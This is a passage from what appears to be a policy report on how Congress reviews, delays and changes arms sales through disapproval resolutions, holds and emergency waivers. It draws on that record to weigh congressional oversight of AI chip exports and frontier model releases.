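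Congress can also put an end date, called a sunset, on the power itself. Madison suggested something similar at the Convention. He expected Congress to limit the duration of laws it doubted, so that supporters would have to renew them rather than opponents having to repeal them. A sunset works somewhat like an approval rule, since the power lapses if Congress does nothing. But Congress votes on a whole programme every few years instead of on each sale. That suits a large number of routine licences, but it would do little about a single bad licence granted the week after a renewal.

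Finally, Congress controls federal spending, so it can forbid an agency to spend its budget on processing a certain kind of licence. Such a limit has the advantages of any rider, but it usually lasts only as long as the funding law that contains it. Funding limits work less well against private developers, who can release a model without federal money.

The president can veto a bill that creates a ban, sunset or approval rule, so Congress may need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to enact it. Once the bill is law, the president cannot remove the restriction without a new law. White's history suggests that Congress has the best chance when a president wants new powers, because presidents mostly accepted legislative vetoes in exchange for them. A president who already has broad authority over chip exports has less reason to bargain, but one who asked for new authority over the release of frontier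 models would have to get it from Congress.

### Committees and congressional agents

A House committee cannot cancel an executive decision, because even the whole House cannot. Presidents objected to committee vetoes long before *Chadha*, even in the decades when they tolerated vetoes by a full chamber. A statute can require the State Department to notify or consult a committee, but it cannot make the committee's consent a legal condition of the sale.

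Committees instead block sales by agreement with the administration, as with the hold on arms sales. The State Department has practical reasons to respect a hold, because the same members write its legislation, question its officials in hearings and can obstruct the next sale. This arrangement is constitutional because either side can abandon it, but that also means it gives the least protection when an administration is most determined to sell.

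Two later Supreme Court decisions bar Congress from appointing someone else to exercise the veto for it. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a federal deficit-reduction law that had the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, work out spending cuts that the president then had to order. Congress could remove the comptroller general for certain reasons by joint resolution. The Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, since Congress would in effect be carrying out the law itself.

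The other case, *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), arose after Congress handed control of Washington's two main airports to a regional authority. Congress insisted on a review board of nine of its members, who could veto the authority's major decisions. They were supposed to serve as individual users of the airports, but the Court was not convinced. It reasoned that the board was unconstitutional whether its power was executive or legislative, because agents of Congress cannot hold executive power and any use of legislative power must pass both chambers and go to the president.

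A joint committee on AI or a technical office inside Congress would therefore be unconstitutional if it had the final say over each chip licence or model release. Either could still investigate, test models and publish advice. To give experts a binding veto, Congress would have to put them in an agency outside its control, but the president's power to dismiss the agency's heads would then be a separate problem.

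### Does export review invade the president's power over foreign affairs?

Some opponents of congressional review go further and argue that Congress intrudes on the president's foreign affairs power even when it acts by law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, answered "Correct" to a social media post that described the AI OVERWATCH Act as an attack on presidential authority, according to Khawam. The Constitution gives the president a leading role abroad, with the power to command the military, negotiate treaties and receive ambassadors. But it gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", which includes exports.

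Khawam replies to the critics that presidents control exports only because Congress has let them. The authority comes from the Arms Export Control Act for weapons and from the Export Control Reform Act for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress has passed four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949. On this view, a president who complains about a review period is objecting to a condition on power that Congress delegated.

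Courts usually test such a dispute using Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Under Jackson's framework, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. It is weakest when Congress has forbidden the action, because the president can then win only by showing that, under the Constitution, Congress has no power over the matter.

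A president who licensed chips that Congress had banned, or who ignored a review period, would be in the weakest position. A president can still win from there, as *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) showed. Congress had passed a law letting American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace on their passports. Successive administrations refused to comply because the United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Supreme Court sided with the president, holding that only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory.

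*Zivotofsky* helps the critics less than it might seem to. The Court based its decision on the recognition of foreign states, on which it thought the country must speak with one voice, and it declined to endorse a general presidential power over foreign affairs. Selling graphics processors to a government does not amount to recognising it, and the Constitution expressly assigns foreign trade to Congress. The objection would be stronger if Congress tried to dictate what the president says in negotiations over chips, or to stop the military from sharing equipment with allies during a war. It is also somewhat stronger for government-to-government arms sales, which can be part of an alliance, than for a private company's sale to a private customer.

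Khawam adds that no court has struck down the AECA's review process in its present form. This offers only limited reassurance, because no joint resolution of disapproval has ever blocked a sale, so no president or exporter has had a blocked sale to sue over. The text of the Constitution and the long series of export laws that presidents have signed and enforced are stronger evidence.

In *Chadha*, nobody doubted that Congress has full authority over immigration, but Congress lost because it had used that authority by the wrong procedure. It must also follow the correct procedure when it uses its power over foreign commerce. The foreign affairs objection hardly arises for a model released only to domestic customers, and Congress can rely there on its power over interstate commerce. Published weights cross borders at once, but Congress has power over both interstate and foreign commerce.

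## Have arms-sale reviews stopped or changed any transfers?

No resolution of disapproval has ever blocked an arms sale. The Congressional Research Service counted 298 such resolutions from 1974 to November 2024, including 171 concurrent resolutions under the old rule and 127 joint resolutions. Senators have since forced votes on at least four more. But presidents have withdrawn sales, removed weapons from them, and waited a year or more for a hold to end. In several of these cases, opposition in Congress was clearly the main reason.

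### What happened to the 300 resolutions

The total is a poor measure of how often Congress has fought a sale. Senators introduced 61 of the concurrent resolutions on a single day, September 7, 1976, and neither chamber passed any of them. Another 22 date from June 5, 2019, when seven senators filed one against each item in a batch of emergency sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Those two days account for more than a quarter of the list. Nobody introduced a resolution between October 1992 and July 2006, although the United States sold many weapons in those years.

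Only six of the joint resolutions passed both chambers:

| Year | Subject | Senate | House | President | Senate override vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Arms for Jordan | 97–1 | Voice vote | Signed | None needed |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | 73–22 | Voice vote, after 356–62 on its own version | Vetoed | 66–34 |
| 1989 | FS-X fighter project with Japan | Voice vote | 241–168 | Vetoed | 66–34 |
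| 2019 | Bombs and related technology for Saudi Arabia and the UAE (three resolutions) | 53–45, 53–45 and 51–45 | 238–190, 237–190 and 238–190 | Vetoed | 45–40, 46–41 and 45–39 |

The override attempts of 1986 and 1989 each fell one vote short of two-thirds. The 1989 attempt concerned the FS-X, a fighter that Japan planned to develop from the F-16's design with American help. This case most resembles a transfer of model weights because Congress worried more about giving away know-how than about the finished aircraft. The resolution that President George H.W. Bush vetoed would have set conditions on the project without stopping it. Before the formal notice to Congress, Bush's officials had gone back to Japan and obtained firmer terms on the American share of the work and on access to the aircraft's software. The deal therefore included some of what members of Congress wanted before they voted.

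### The radar planes of 1981

In 1981 President Reagan wanted to sell Saudi Arabia five AWACS radar planes, which can track other aircraft from far away. The package also included missiles and extra fuel tanks for F-15 fighters the Saudis had already bought. NZPA-Reuter's *Senate agrees to sell U.S. radar planes to Saudis* put its value at $8.5 billion and called it the largest single American arms sale ever proposed. Israel objected strongly to the sale.

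The 1981 sale of AWACS planes to Saudi Arabia was the last big fight under the old rule, which required only a majority in each chamber to block a sale. Opponents seemed to have those majorities before Reagan formally notified Congress on October 1. In June, 54 senators signed a letter urging him to cancel the sale, and 224 representatives also publicly opposed it, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Majority on Hill urges an end to AWACS deal* (1981). American officials spent part of the summer negotiating extra safeguards with the Saudis.

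The House rejected the sale on October 14 by 301 votes to 111. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then opposed it by only 9 to 8. JTA, a news agency that covers Jewish affairs, reported that Senator Larry Pressler, until then a leading opponent, had sided with the administration after a phone call from Reagan. Reagan had promised to send senators a letter with assurances about the security of the equipment and the safety of Israel.

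Reagan talked personally to at least half the Senate. On the eve of the vote, nine undecided senators came out in support of the sale, as did Roger Jepsen, who had helped lead the opposition. JTA reported that three more opponents, Slade Gorton, Mark Andrews and William Cohen, announced on the day of the vote that they had switched sides. The resolution failed 48 to 52. If those four had stayed with the opposition, it would have passed 52 to 48, and Reagan could not have vetoed it.

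Opponents still won written commitments in Reagan's letter, on matters such as sharing the radar data and using the planes only for defence. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 1985 Congress passed a law requiring the president to certify, before delivery, that the commitments had been met.

Senators had good reason to want that in a law. In 1978 President Carter had won a similar vote on the original F-15s, 54 to 44, with the help of several concessions. The Heritage Foundation's *The AWACS Sale* lists among them a promise not to supply equipment that would increase the jets' range or ability to attack ground targets. After losing the 1980 election, Carter decided in principle to supply such equipment, and the Reagan administration announced in March 1981, less than three years after the vote, that it would sell it.

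The AWACS handover was still incomplete in June 1986, when the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that some members of Congress were threatening to block it. The review probably added a few months in 1981 and led to the conditions on the sale. The wait of almost five years also included building the aircraft and training crews.

### The missiles of 1986

Reagan's next large fight over Saudi arms came under the new rule, which let him veto a resolution blocking a sale. On April 8, 1986, he proposed to sell 1,700 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 Stinger anti-aircraft missile launchers with 600 reloads. The Stingers were the most controversial part. One person can carry a Stinger and fire it from the shoulder, so members of Congress feared that terrorists might get hold of some.

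In early May, both chambers of Congress passed a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia by more than two-thirds. Reagan vetoed the resolution on May 21 and, in a letter to the Senate majority leader that day, dropped the Stinger missiles from the package, cutting its value from about $354 million to $265 million. On June 5 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, and the Saudis got the other missiles.

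Support for blocking the sale fell from 73 senators in the first vote to 66 in the second. Removing the Stingers may have won over some senators, but the veto had also changed what they were voting on. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the authority of the presidency was at stake, and JTA reported that several senators who had opposed the sale in May now agreed. Reagan invited senators to breakfast at the White House, and even Carter lobbied for him. A president defending a veto can therefore win votes from senators who still oppose the sale, which makes an override harder than the first vote suggests.

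Even so, this is the clearest case of Congress changing a package. The president dropped a specific weapon from it on the day of the veto, when he faced an upcoming vote that he might well lose.

### Sales that presidents withdrew or shelved

Congress had won a concession under the original law within a year of its passage. In July 1975 President Ford notified Congress of a sale of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles to Jordan. Opponents worried that Jordan could move the launchers forward to cover an attack on Israel. Ford withdrew the notice before the 20-day review period ended because Congress was likely to block the sale. He resubmitted the sale in September with a written assurance that Jordan would keep the missiles at fixed sites, and it went ahead after a delay of about two months. Congress also had a reason to settle, because King Hussein had publicly threatened to buy from the Soviet Union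 instead.

Jordan was also the buyer in the only case where a resolution became law. In October 1985 Reagan proposed a package worth nearly $2 billion, including 40 advanced fighters. Congress passed a resolution barring the sale before March 1, 1986, unless Jordan and Israel had begun direct and meaningful peace talks. Reagan signed it because it gave him a few months to make progress on those talks. As the deadline approached and the talks had not begun, he faced another defeat in Congress, and in February he postponed the sale indefinitely.

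The Congressional Research Service treats this as a postponed sale, not a blocked one. That is legally correct, since the ban had an end date and the president chose not to try again. But a buyer would hardly notice the difference, as Jordan did not receive its first F-16s until 1997, three years after it made peace with Israel. Congress was the main reason the sale failed in 1986, while the peace treaty better explains why a later one succeeded.

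Saudi Arabia lost or waited for several purchases in the same period:

- In March 1984 Reagan withdrew plans to sell Stingers to Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Congress was hostile, and King Hussein had just criticised American policy in a newspaper interview, which made the sale harder to defend. The Saudis received 400 of the missiles about two months later through an emergency waiver.
- In 1985 the Saudis wanted more F-15s, but the administration did not formally propose the sale because it expected to lose.
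- In June 1987 Reagan withdrew a plan to sell 1,600 Maverick missiles, which aircraft fire at targets on the ground. He revived it that autumn as part of a larger package and then dropped the Mavericks in a deal with senators, who let the rest go through.
- In September 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Bush administration planned a Saudi package of about $20 billion. It sent Congress only about $7 billion of that at first.

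The blocked 1985 sale of F-15s to Saudi Arabia is the hardest case to count as a success for Congress. That September, the Saudis agreed to buy 72 Tornado combat aircraft from Britain instead. They still got advanced aircraft, and American officials had less say over how they used them. Whether a veto stops a transfer or only changes the supplier depends on who else makes the product, so the United States is in a stronger position on the most advanced AI chips than it was on fighters.

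### What holds have achieved

Khawam thinks the informal stage matters more than the formal vote. Its confidentiality makes this hard to check, but a few holds became public.

In June 2017 Bob Corker, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, held up sales of lethal weapons to the Gulf monarchies. He wanted them to settle a dispute in which Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others had cut off Qatar. The hold delayed sales for about eight months but didn't settle the dispute, which continued for almost three years after Corker lifted the hold in February 2018.

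The hold on precision-guided munitions for Saudi Arabia and the UAE lasted longer, about a year. Bob Menendez, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the roughly $2 billion sale in the spring of 2018 because Saudi-led forces were killing civilians in Yemen. Opposition grew after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October. The hold ended in May 2019, when the administration declared an emergency and went ahead with the sale. Nothing suggests that Menendez got the package changed, but a year's delay in supplying bombs can matter a good deal during a war.

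The executive branch had also delayed these weapons. In December 2016 President Obama stopped a sale of guided munitions to Saudi Arabia over civilian deaths, and President Trump revived it in 2017. A Senate vote to block that sale failed 47 to 53. The time between the original plan and delivery therefore overstates the delay Congress caused, because part of it resulted from Obama's decision.

Turkey's F-16 purchase is the best evidence that lawmakers can win concessions by placing a hold on a sale. Turkey asked for 40 new fighters and equipment to modernise 79 older ones in October 2021. The State Department informally notified the committees in January 2023, and Menendez, by then the chair, refused to clear the sale. His objections included Turkey's human rights record, its flights over Greek islands and its refusal to let Sweden join NATO. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership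 on January 23, 2024. Three days later the administration formally notified Congress of the $23 billion sale.

A senator forced a vote on the sale anyway and lost by 13 to 79. The margin makes sense if most senators thought they already had what they wanted. The executive branch took the first 15 of the 27 months between request and notice, so the hold accounts for about a year. Turkey was also under pressure from President Biden, who wanted Sweden in NATO, and Sweden had made concessions of its own. Menendez had given up the chair in September 2023 after prosecutors charged him with bribery, which removed the sale's most determined opponent. Congress can fairly claim to have helped tie the fighters to Sweden's membership, but it got less on human rights.

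Members of Congress have also stopped a sale by refusing to subsidise it. In March 2016 the sale of eight F-16s to Pakistan easily survived review when the Senate voted 71 to 24 against taking up a resolution on it. But Pakistan expected American military aid to cover roughly $430 million of the price of about $700 million, and members of Congress objected. In May the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired later that month when Pakistan failed to accept it. Congress did not need a two-thirds majority because it was refusing to fund the sale rather than trying to forbid it, but this method would not work against a buyer rich enough to pay the full price.

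### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The most recent resolutions fell well short of blocking a sale. On June 11, 2025, the Senate voted 56 to 39 against taking up a resolution on armed drones for Qatar, and then by the same margin against taking up one on helicopters and other equipment for the UAE. Reuters' *US Senate rejects bids to block arms sales to Qatar, UAE* (2025) valued the two sales at $1.9 billion and $1.6 billion.

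Much of the debate on these weapons was about AI chips. Chris Murphy, the Democrat who moved the UAE resolution, and Jeff Merkley alleged that the Emiratis had gained access to advanced chips by steering $2 billion through a cryptocurrency business owned largely by President Trump's family. The Republican Tim Scott replied that he had seen no clear evidence that anyone had broken the law (Congressional Record, *Motion to Discharge*, 2025). The law did not require the administration to notify Congress of the chip exports, so senators had no resolution on chips to debate. They used the helicopter sale to raise the issue instead, and Murphy admitted that the two resolutions were "imperfect vehicles".

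That substitution lost them votes. Five Democrats joined the Republicans, and one of them, Chris Coons, explained why in *Senator Coons Statement on Joint Resolution of Disapproval Vote* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025). He called Trump's second term corrupt but thought the resolutions were aimed at other countries and would not hold the president to account. Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that the resolutions were partisan politics and not oversight. Risch had a point about these sales, since the sponsors described both buyers as important partners. But if Congress had been entitled to review the chip exports, the senators could have argued about them directly.

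The votes on Israel show more movement. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has forced most of them:

| When the Senate voted | Most votes for blocking a sale to Israel |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 19 |
| Spring 2025 | 15 |
| July 2025 | 27 |
| April 2026 | 40 |

The April 2026 votes were on blocking sales to Israel of bulldozers worth $295 million and 12,000 bombs worth $151.8 million, according to Roll Call's *Sanders’ effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). The bulldozer resolution failed by 40 to 59 and the bomb resolution by 36 to 63. On the bombs, 11 Democrats joined every Republican who voted, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Sanders describes a rise from 11 votes to 40 in his office's *Sanders Statement on Overwhelming Majority of Democratic Caucus Opposing Arms Sales*. The 11 came from an earlier vote on requesting a human rights report,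 so 19 is a fairer starting point for votes on sales.

Forcing senators to vote made the change in the Democratic Party visible but probably did little to cause it. AP (2026) links this change to the Israeli campaigns in Gaza, Iran and Lebanon. Mark Kelly, a moderate Democrat who supported Sanders this time, told the Senate that he would not abandon Israel but that the war with Iran had no clear strategy. The sales did not change. The administration had approved the bulldozers in February 2025, more than a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

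Reviews can still be useful for the publicity they create. Khawam argues that formal notice lets journalists and campaigners focus on a decision before it is final. Voters and later candidates can also use the record of how each senator voted. Formal notice and recorded votes would both be new for chip exports, since the companies and the government now settle most licences in private.

### Why neither defeats nor delays measure influence

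Congress can influence arms sales without voting on them, because a president who expects to lose a vote has little reason to propose the sale. Political scientists call this anticipated reaction, meaning that officials adjust a plan to what they think others will accept. The Congressional Research Service says Congress "may" have dissuaded presidents from formally proposing some sales. This is hard to confirm because an unproposed sale seldom leaves a public record.

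Counting only the sales that Congress votes down can understate its influence. Suppose an administration considers 100 large sales, and Congress dislikes ten of them. Officials drop three after talking to the committees, remove a weapon from three more, and send the other four unchanged. Opponents force votes on those four and lose them all. The public record then shows 97 sales and no defeats, although Congress changed the outcome of six of the ten it disliked.

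Now suppose 20 of the other sales arrive late because a factory is busy or a buyer runs short of money. Someone who also blamed Congress for these delays would count 26 cases of influence, although Congress affected only six sales.

The UAE's attempt to buy F-35 fighters shows how easy it would be to make this second mistake. In December 2020 the Senate voted 46 to 50 and 47 to 49 against taking up two resolutions opposing a $23 billion package of F-35s, drones and munitions. The sponsors feared that the weapons would be used in Yemen and that sensitive information could reach Russia or China, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Votes Down Measures Aimed At Blocking $23 Billion Arms Sale*. A year later the UAE suspended talks on the purchase, but the resolutions had failed. The talks stalled because the UAE found the Biden administration's conditions too strict. Those conditions were meant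 partly to protect the aircraft's technology from China. The senators' concerns may have encouraged the administration to insist on them, or officials may have reached the same view on their own.

To estimate the effect of reviews properly, a researcher would need a list of the sales that officials considered, including those they never sent to Congress. The informal notices to the committees would be a good start, but they are confidential and leave out ideas that officials abandoned earlier. Without that list, case histories are the best evidence, but they cover famous disputes more than the many sales that nobody contested.

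The 1983 ruling on legislative vetoes made arms sales much harder for Congress to block, so it offers a rough test of whether presidents gave way only when Congress had the formal power to win. If they did, concessions should have become rarer after the ruling. Instead, they continued for some years. Reagan dropped Stinger missiles from a Saudi sale in 1986 and Maverick missiles from another in 1987. But in those years opponents of Saudi sales had close to the two-thirds of the Senate needed to override a veto, so they could still threaten to win.

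Smaller groups of opponents have obtained much less. In 2019 they had a majority in both chambers, but Trump vetoed their resolutions and didn't change the sales. The 47 senators who opposed the F-35 sale in 2020 and the 40 who opposed the bulldozers in 2026 got no visible concession either. These few cases suggest that a disapproval vote sways a president mainly when an override looks possible, but other things also changed between the 1980s and the 2020s, including how closely members of Congress follow a president of their own party.

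### How much each kind of influence amounts to

| Effect on sales | Verdict | Best case | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Almost never by vote; occasionally by making a president give up | Jordan, 1985–86 | High for votes, moderate for withdrawals |
| Changing | Sometimes, usually one weapon or a condition on its use | Stingers removed in 1986 | High |
| Delaying | Often enough to matter, commonly for two months to a year | Saudi munitions, 2018–19 | Moderate |
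| Publicising | Reliable in the Senate, though with little effect on the sale itself | Israel votes, 2024–26 | High |

The evidence that reviews have changed sales is stronger than the evidence that they have delayed them, because in the best cases a dated letter records a concession by the president. Delays usually have several causes, and officials can always cite one other than the review. Delay could still be the more valuable effect for AI chips, because a year is long enough for a newer generation to overtake the one the buyer ordered.

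## How have presidents proceeded despite a review or a hold?

A president who does not want to wait for Congress can lawfully give it formal notice of a sale while a member still has a hold on it, end the review period by certifying an emergency, or approve transfers too small to need notice. If Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, the president can veto it. The first Trump administration used most of these options to arm Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). This is the best-documented case because a government watchdog later investigated it.

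### The emergency of May 2019

By late March 2019, members of Congress had holds on 16 sales to the two countries. They objected mainly to the air war in Yemen, where the United Nations estimated that strikes by the Saudi-led coalition had caused 10,852 civilian casualties since March 2015. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked for ways to go ahead with the sales, and on April 3 his staff proposed an emergency certification. On May 4 he asked them to complete it by May 24. Pompeo briefed Congress on threats from Iran on May 21 and certified the emergency two days later.

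This chronology comes from the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020). The department blacked out some dates and most delivery figures in the public version, but they appear in the full copy that Engel (2020), then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent to its members.

The dates weaken the case for urgency. If the department had sent formal notice on April 3, even the 30-day review period would have ended in early May. Staff instead took 50 days to prepare a certification that let the department skip that review. Officials told the investigators that Pompeo's final decision coincided with more threatening activity by Iran, which may well be true, but he had set the target date almost three weeks earlier.

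The certification covered 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion, including one in which the UAE would transfer guided bombs to Jordan. Members had holds on 15 of the 22, and six of those holds were more than a year old. Guided munitions and related items made up at least $3.8 billion of the held sales. The package also included engine repairs, training for a presidential guard and a project to reform a defence ministry, none of which seems likely to be needed within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service notes that it also included an agreement to make guided bomb components in Saudi Arabia.

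By June the department had issued all 13 export licences in the package and approved the transfer to Jordan. On June 20 the Senate passed all 22 resolutions against the transfers, voting on two separately and the other 20 together. The House passed only three, all on guided munitions, and President Trump vetoed them on July 24. Five days later the Senate failed to override the vetoes, falling 11 or 12 votes short each time.

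The waiver let the department license the exports before Congress voted on them, so companies could ship while Congress was still considering the resolutions. It probably did not decide the outcome, since Trump could have vetoed the same resolutions during an ordinary review.

### How long the emergency weapons took to arrive

When the inspector general's staff examined the sales in late 2019, about half a year after the certification, the buyers had received everything in only 4 of the 22 transfers. The department expected deliveries to begin by the end of 2019 in 11 of the transfers, and in 2020 or later in at least 5.

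Government-to-government sales moved most slowly. The Pentagon had issued six of the eight letters of offer by November. Buyers had signed three of them and rejected one. They had accepted the offer and transferred the money for only $20 million of the $3.9 billion in these sales, or about half of one percent.

Commercial sales were quicker, and guided munitions were among the first items to arrive. The waiver therefore sped up delivery of some of the weapons that members of Congress most wanted to stop, but had little effect on much of the rest.

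The State Department complained that these figures were out of date by the time the report appeared, and said the most critical commercial deliveries had followed almost immediately. It also argued that the certification was "perhaps the most major 'deliverable'" because it sent friends and enemies a message of American resolve. That defence is candid, but a president can send a message without skipping the review.

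### What the inspector general did and did not examine

The State Department Office of Inspector General conducted 46 interviews and examined how the department had prepared the certification, what it had done to reduce civilian harm in Yemen, and how it handled transfers too small to report to Congress. Pompeo sent a written statement instead of giving an interview.

The office concluded that the certification met the AECA's requirements, meaning that Pompeo had sent Congress the right documents with the required contents. The department called this narrow conclusion the report's principal finding. The office did not assess whether Iran's threats amounted to an emergency, because the Act does not define the term.

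The second, more critical finding was that the department had not fully assessed the risks of the guided munitions or taken steps to reduce civilian casualties and legal concerns. The department disagreed that the law required such steps and said it had carried out due diligence on every sale. The details are in a classified annex, parts of which the department withheld from Congress, citing executive privilege.

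The inquiry also changed leaders before the report was ready. Inspector General Steve Linick lost his job in May 2020, and his temporary replacement recused himself, so a deputy finished the report. The review gave Congress useful facts, but they arrived 15 months after the certification and came from an office whose head the president could dismiss.

### Transfers too small to report

Between January 2017 and the review in late 2019, the State Department approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE that fell below the thresholds for notifying Congress. Together they were worth an estimated $11.2 billion, more than the emergency package. The average transfer was worth about $2.7 million, below the $14 million threshold for major defence equipment.

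Some of these transfers contained components of guided munitions, while members of Congress had holds on larger sales of similar items. In 2018 and 2019, the under secretary for arms control told the secretary of state that the department intended to approve more of these transfers despite the holds. The department replied to the inspector general that it had no practice of matching its approvals to "informal, non-binding" holds. Its position was legally correct, since Congress itself had set the thresholds.

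The office did not report that anyone had split a large order to stay under the limit, and many of the 4,221 transfers were probably routine. But small transfers can weaken a hold even if nobody intended evasion. A member who delays a shipment of complete bombs achieves less if the buyer can keep receiving parts for them.

### From rare exception to regular tool

The inspector general counted three uses of the AECA waiver before 2019. The Congressional Research Service also lists Israel and Kuwait among the earlier recipients, so that count may be slightly low. Presidents have used the waiver at least ten times since then, including the 2019 certification.

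| Date | Buyers | What the waiver covered | Conflict at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | North Yemen | Arms for use against South Yemen | Fighting between the two Yemens |
| 1984 | Saudi Arabia | Stinger missiles | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1990 | Saudi Arabia | Arms to defend against Iraq | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait |
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Jordan | 22 transfers, $8.1 billion | Tension with Iran, war in Yemen |
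| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition | Russia's invasion |
| December 2023 (twice) | Israel | Tank and artillery rounds | War in Gaza |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Support for Hawk air defence missiles; three HIMARS rocket launchers | Russia's invasion |
| 2025 | Israel | Nearly $3 billion of arms | Conflict in Gaza |
| March 2026 (at least twice) | Israel, the UAE, Kuwait, Jordan | About $660 million for Israel; at least $16.5 billion for the others | War with Iran |
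| May 2026 | Israel, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, the UAE | About $25.8 billion, mostly Patriot missiles | War with Iran |

President Biden's waivers covered a few items, while the 2026 waivers total roughly $43 billion, more than five times the 2019 package. Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane* describes the March waivers, issued within weeks of the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Senator Bernie Sanders tried to block the sales to Israel with resolutions of disapproval, but by then the review period no longer prevented a contract.

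The waiver of May 1, 2026, also shows how a sale can grow after Congress has first reviewed it. The State Department announced $8.6 billion of sales that day, according to Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026). The largest was $4.01 billion of Patriot missiles and services for Qatar, as Dawn's *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* reported. But the notices printed in the Congressional Record (2026) also enlarged three older Patriot sales:

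| Buyer | Original notice | Value at first | Added in May 2026 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 2019 | $2.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Kuwait | 2020 | $0.8 billion | $9.3 billion | $10.1 billion |
| UAE | 2019 | $2.7 billion | $6.25 billion | $17.7 billion |

The UAE's total also includes two earlier increases. Together, the three additions come to about $17.2 billion, twice the announced amount. Additions this large would normally start new review periods.

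Secretary of State Marco Rubio worded the emergency determination to cover "any further amendments" to the cost, quantity or requirements of these sales. Read literally, this would let the administration enlarge the sales again without a review, perhaps after the fighting has ended. A court might reject such a broad reading if anyone had standing to sue.

### Sending formal notice over a hold

An administration can also disregard a hold. In February 2025 the Trump administration formally notified Congress of about $8 billion in arms sales to Israel, although Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, still had a hold on them. Holds have no legal force, so the administration did not have to declare an emergency to proceed.

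Formally notifying Congress of a sale despite a member's hold is a milder step than a waiver. Congress keeps its full review period and can still vote before the government signs anything. The member loses only the chance to bargain in private. If an administration is willing to do this regularly, members can no longer expect an objection to delay a sale for a year, as objections from Meeks's colleagues in the Senate did with the sale of fighters to Turkey.

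Members still place holds. In September 2026 Meeks refused to clear a $2.8 billion sale to Israel that included 40,000 bombs of 2,000 pounds each. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had held up the same sale since July, according to *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel* (Everett and Mueller, 2026). ABC News judged that Meeks's objection was unlikely to affect the sale, since Rubio could certify an emergency as he had done before (*Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs*, 2026). This waiver weakens a hold even before anyone uses it, because both sides know the administration can use it to end the dispute.

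### Were the emergencies real?

Some of the emergencies were plainly real. Iraqi troops had just overrun Kuwait when President George H.W. Bush used the emergency waiver for Saudi Arabia in 1990, and Ukraine was fighting off an invasion when it received ammunition in 2022. In the May 2026 justification, Rubio wrote that each of the five buyers had suffered hundreds of missile and drone strikes, and that four of them had used Patriots to intercept many of the attacks. A country under such attack has good reason to want more interceptors.

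The executive branch also has a fair argument for overriding holds. The member who places a hold may represent a view that most of Congress rejects, and officials who override it with a formal notice return the decision to the procedure Congress enacted. This argument does not justify an emergency waiver, which also removes the review period in that procedure.

Critics mostly accept that the wars are real but dispute whether skipping the review helps. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Responsible Statecraft that a war is "necessary, but not sufficient" to justify a waiver. Meeks pointed out that only one of the items in the March 2026 package for the UAE, Kuwait and Jordan was available for export. Manufacturers still had to produce nearly everything else, although some of Israel's bombs would come from existing stock. The Quincy Institute, which publishes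 Responsible Statecraft, opposes much of American military policy, but the point about availability rests largely on State Department announcements.

An administration could reply that a buyer who signs a month earlier also gets an earlier place in the production queue. That is some benefit, but a small one if the factory needs years. The gain is smaller still for Israel, whose review lasts only 15 days. (Rubio cited a 30-day wait for all five countries in May.)

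The case for a waiver is therefore strong for ammunition that can ship within a week and weak for most of the 2019 package. The case for sending Patriots to the Gulf states under a waiver falls in between, because the need was urgent but a short review would have delayed only the small part of the order that was ready to ship.

The Stimson Center's *Emergency Declaration for Arms Transfers to Israel* warned that President Biden's two waivers for Israel in quick succession suggested a "worrying normalization" of presidents waiving congressional oversight. The record since then supports that warning. It does not prove that officials want to end the reviews for good, as some critics suspect, because the much larger war in 2026 could also explain the later waivers.

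### Why Congress kept the waiver

Majorities in both chambers opposed some of the 2019 sales but did not remove the power that let those sales skip review, probably in large part because they lacked the votes. The Senate's fast track applies to a resolution against a particular sale, not to a bill that changes the AECA, so repeal would normally have needed 60 senators. The resolutions had won at most 53. Trump could then have vetoed the repeal too.

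Congress's incentive to restrict the waiver probably weakened after Biden took office in 2021, because Democrats who had objected to Pompeo's certification would have been restricting their own party's president. From 2022 the waiver also helped Ukraine, which had wide support in Congress. Many members may dislike how a president uses the power but still want it available if another country is invaded.

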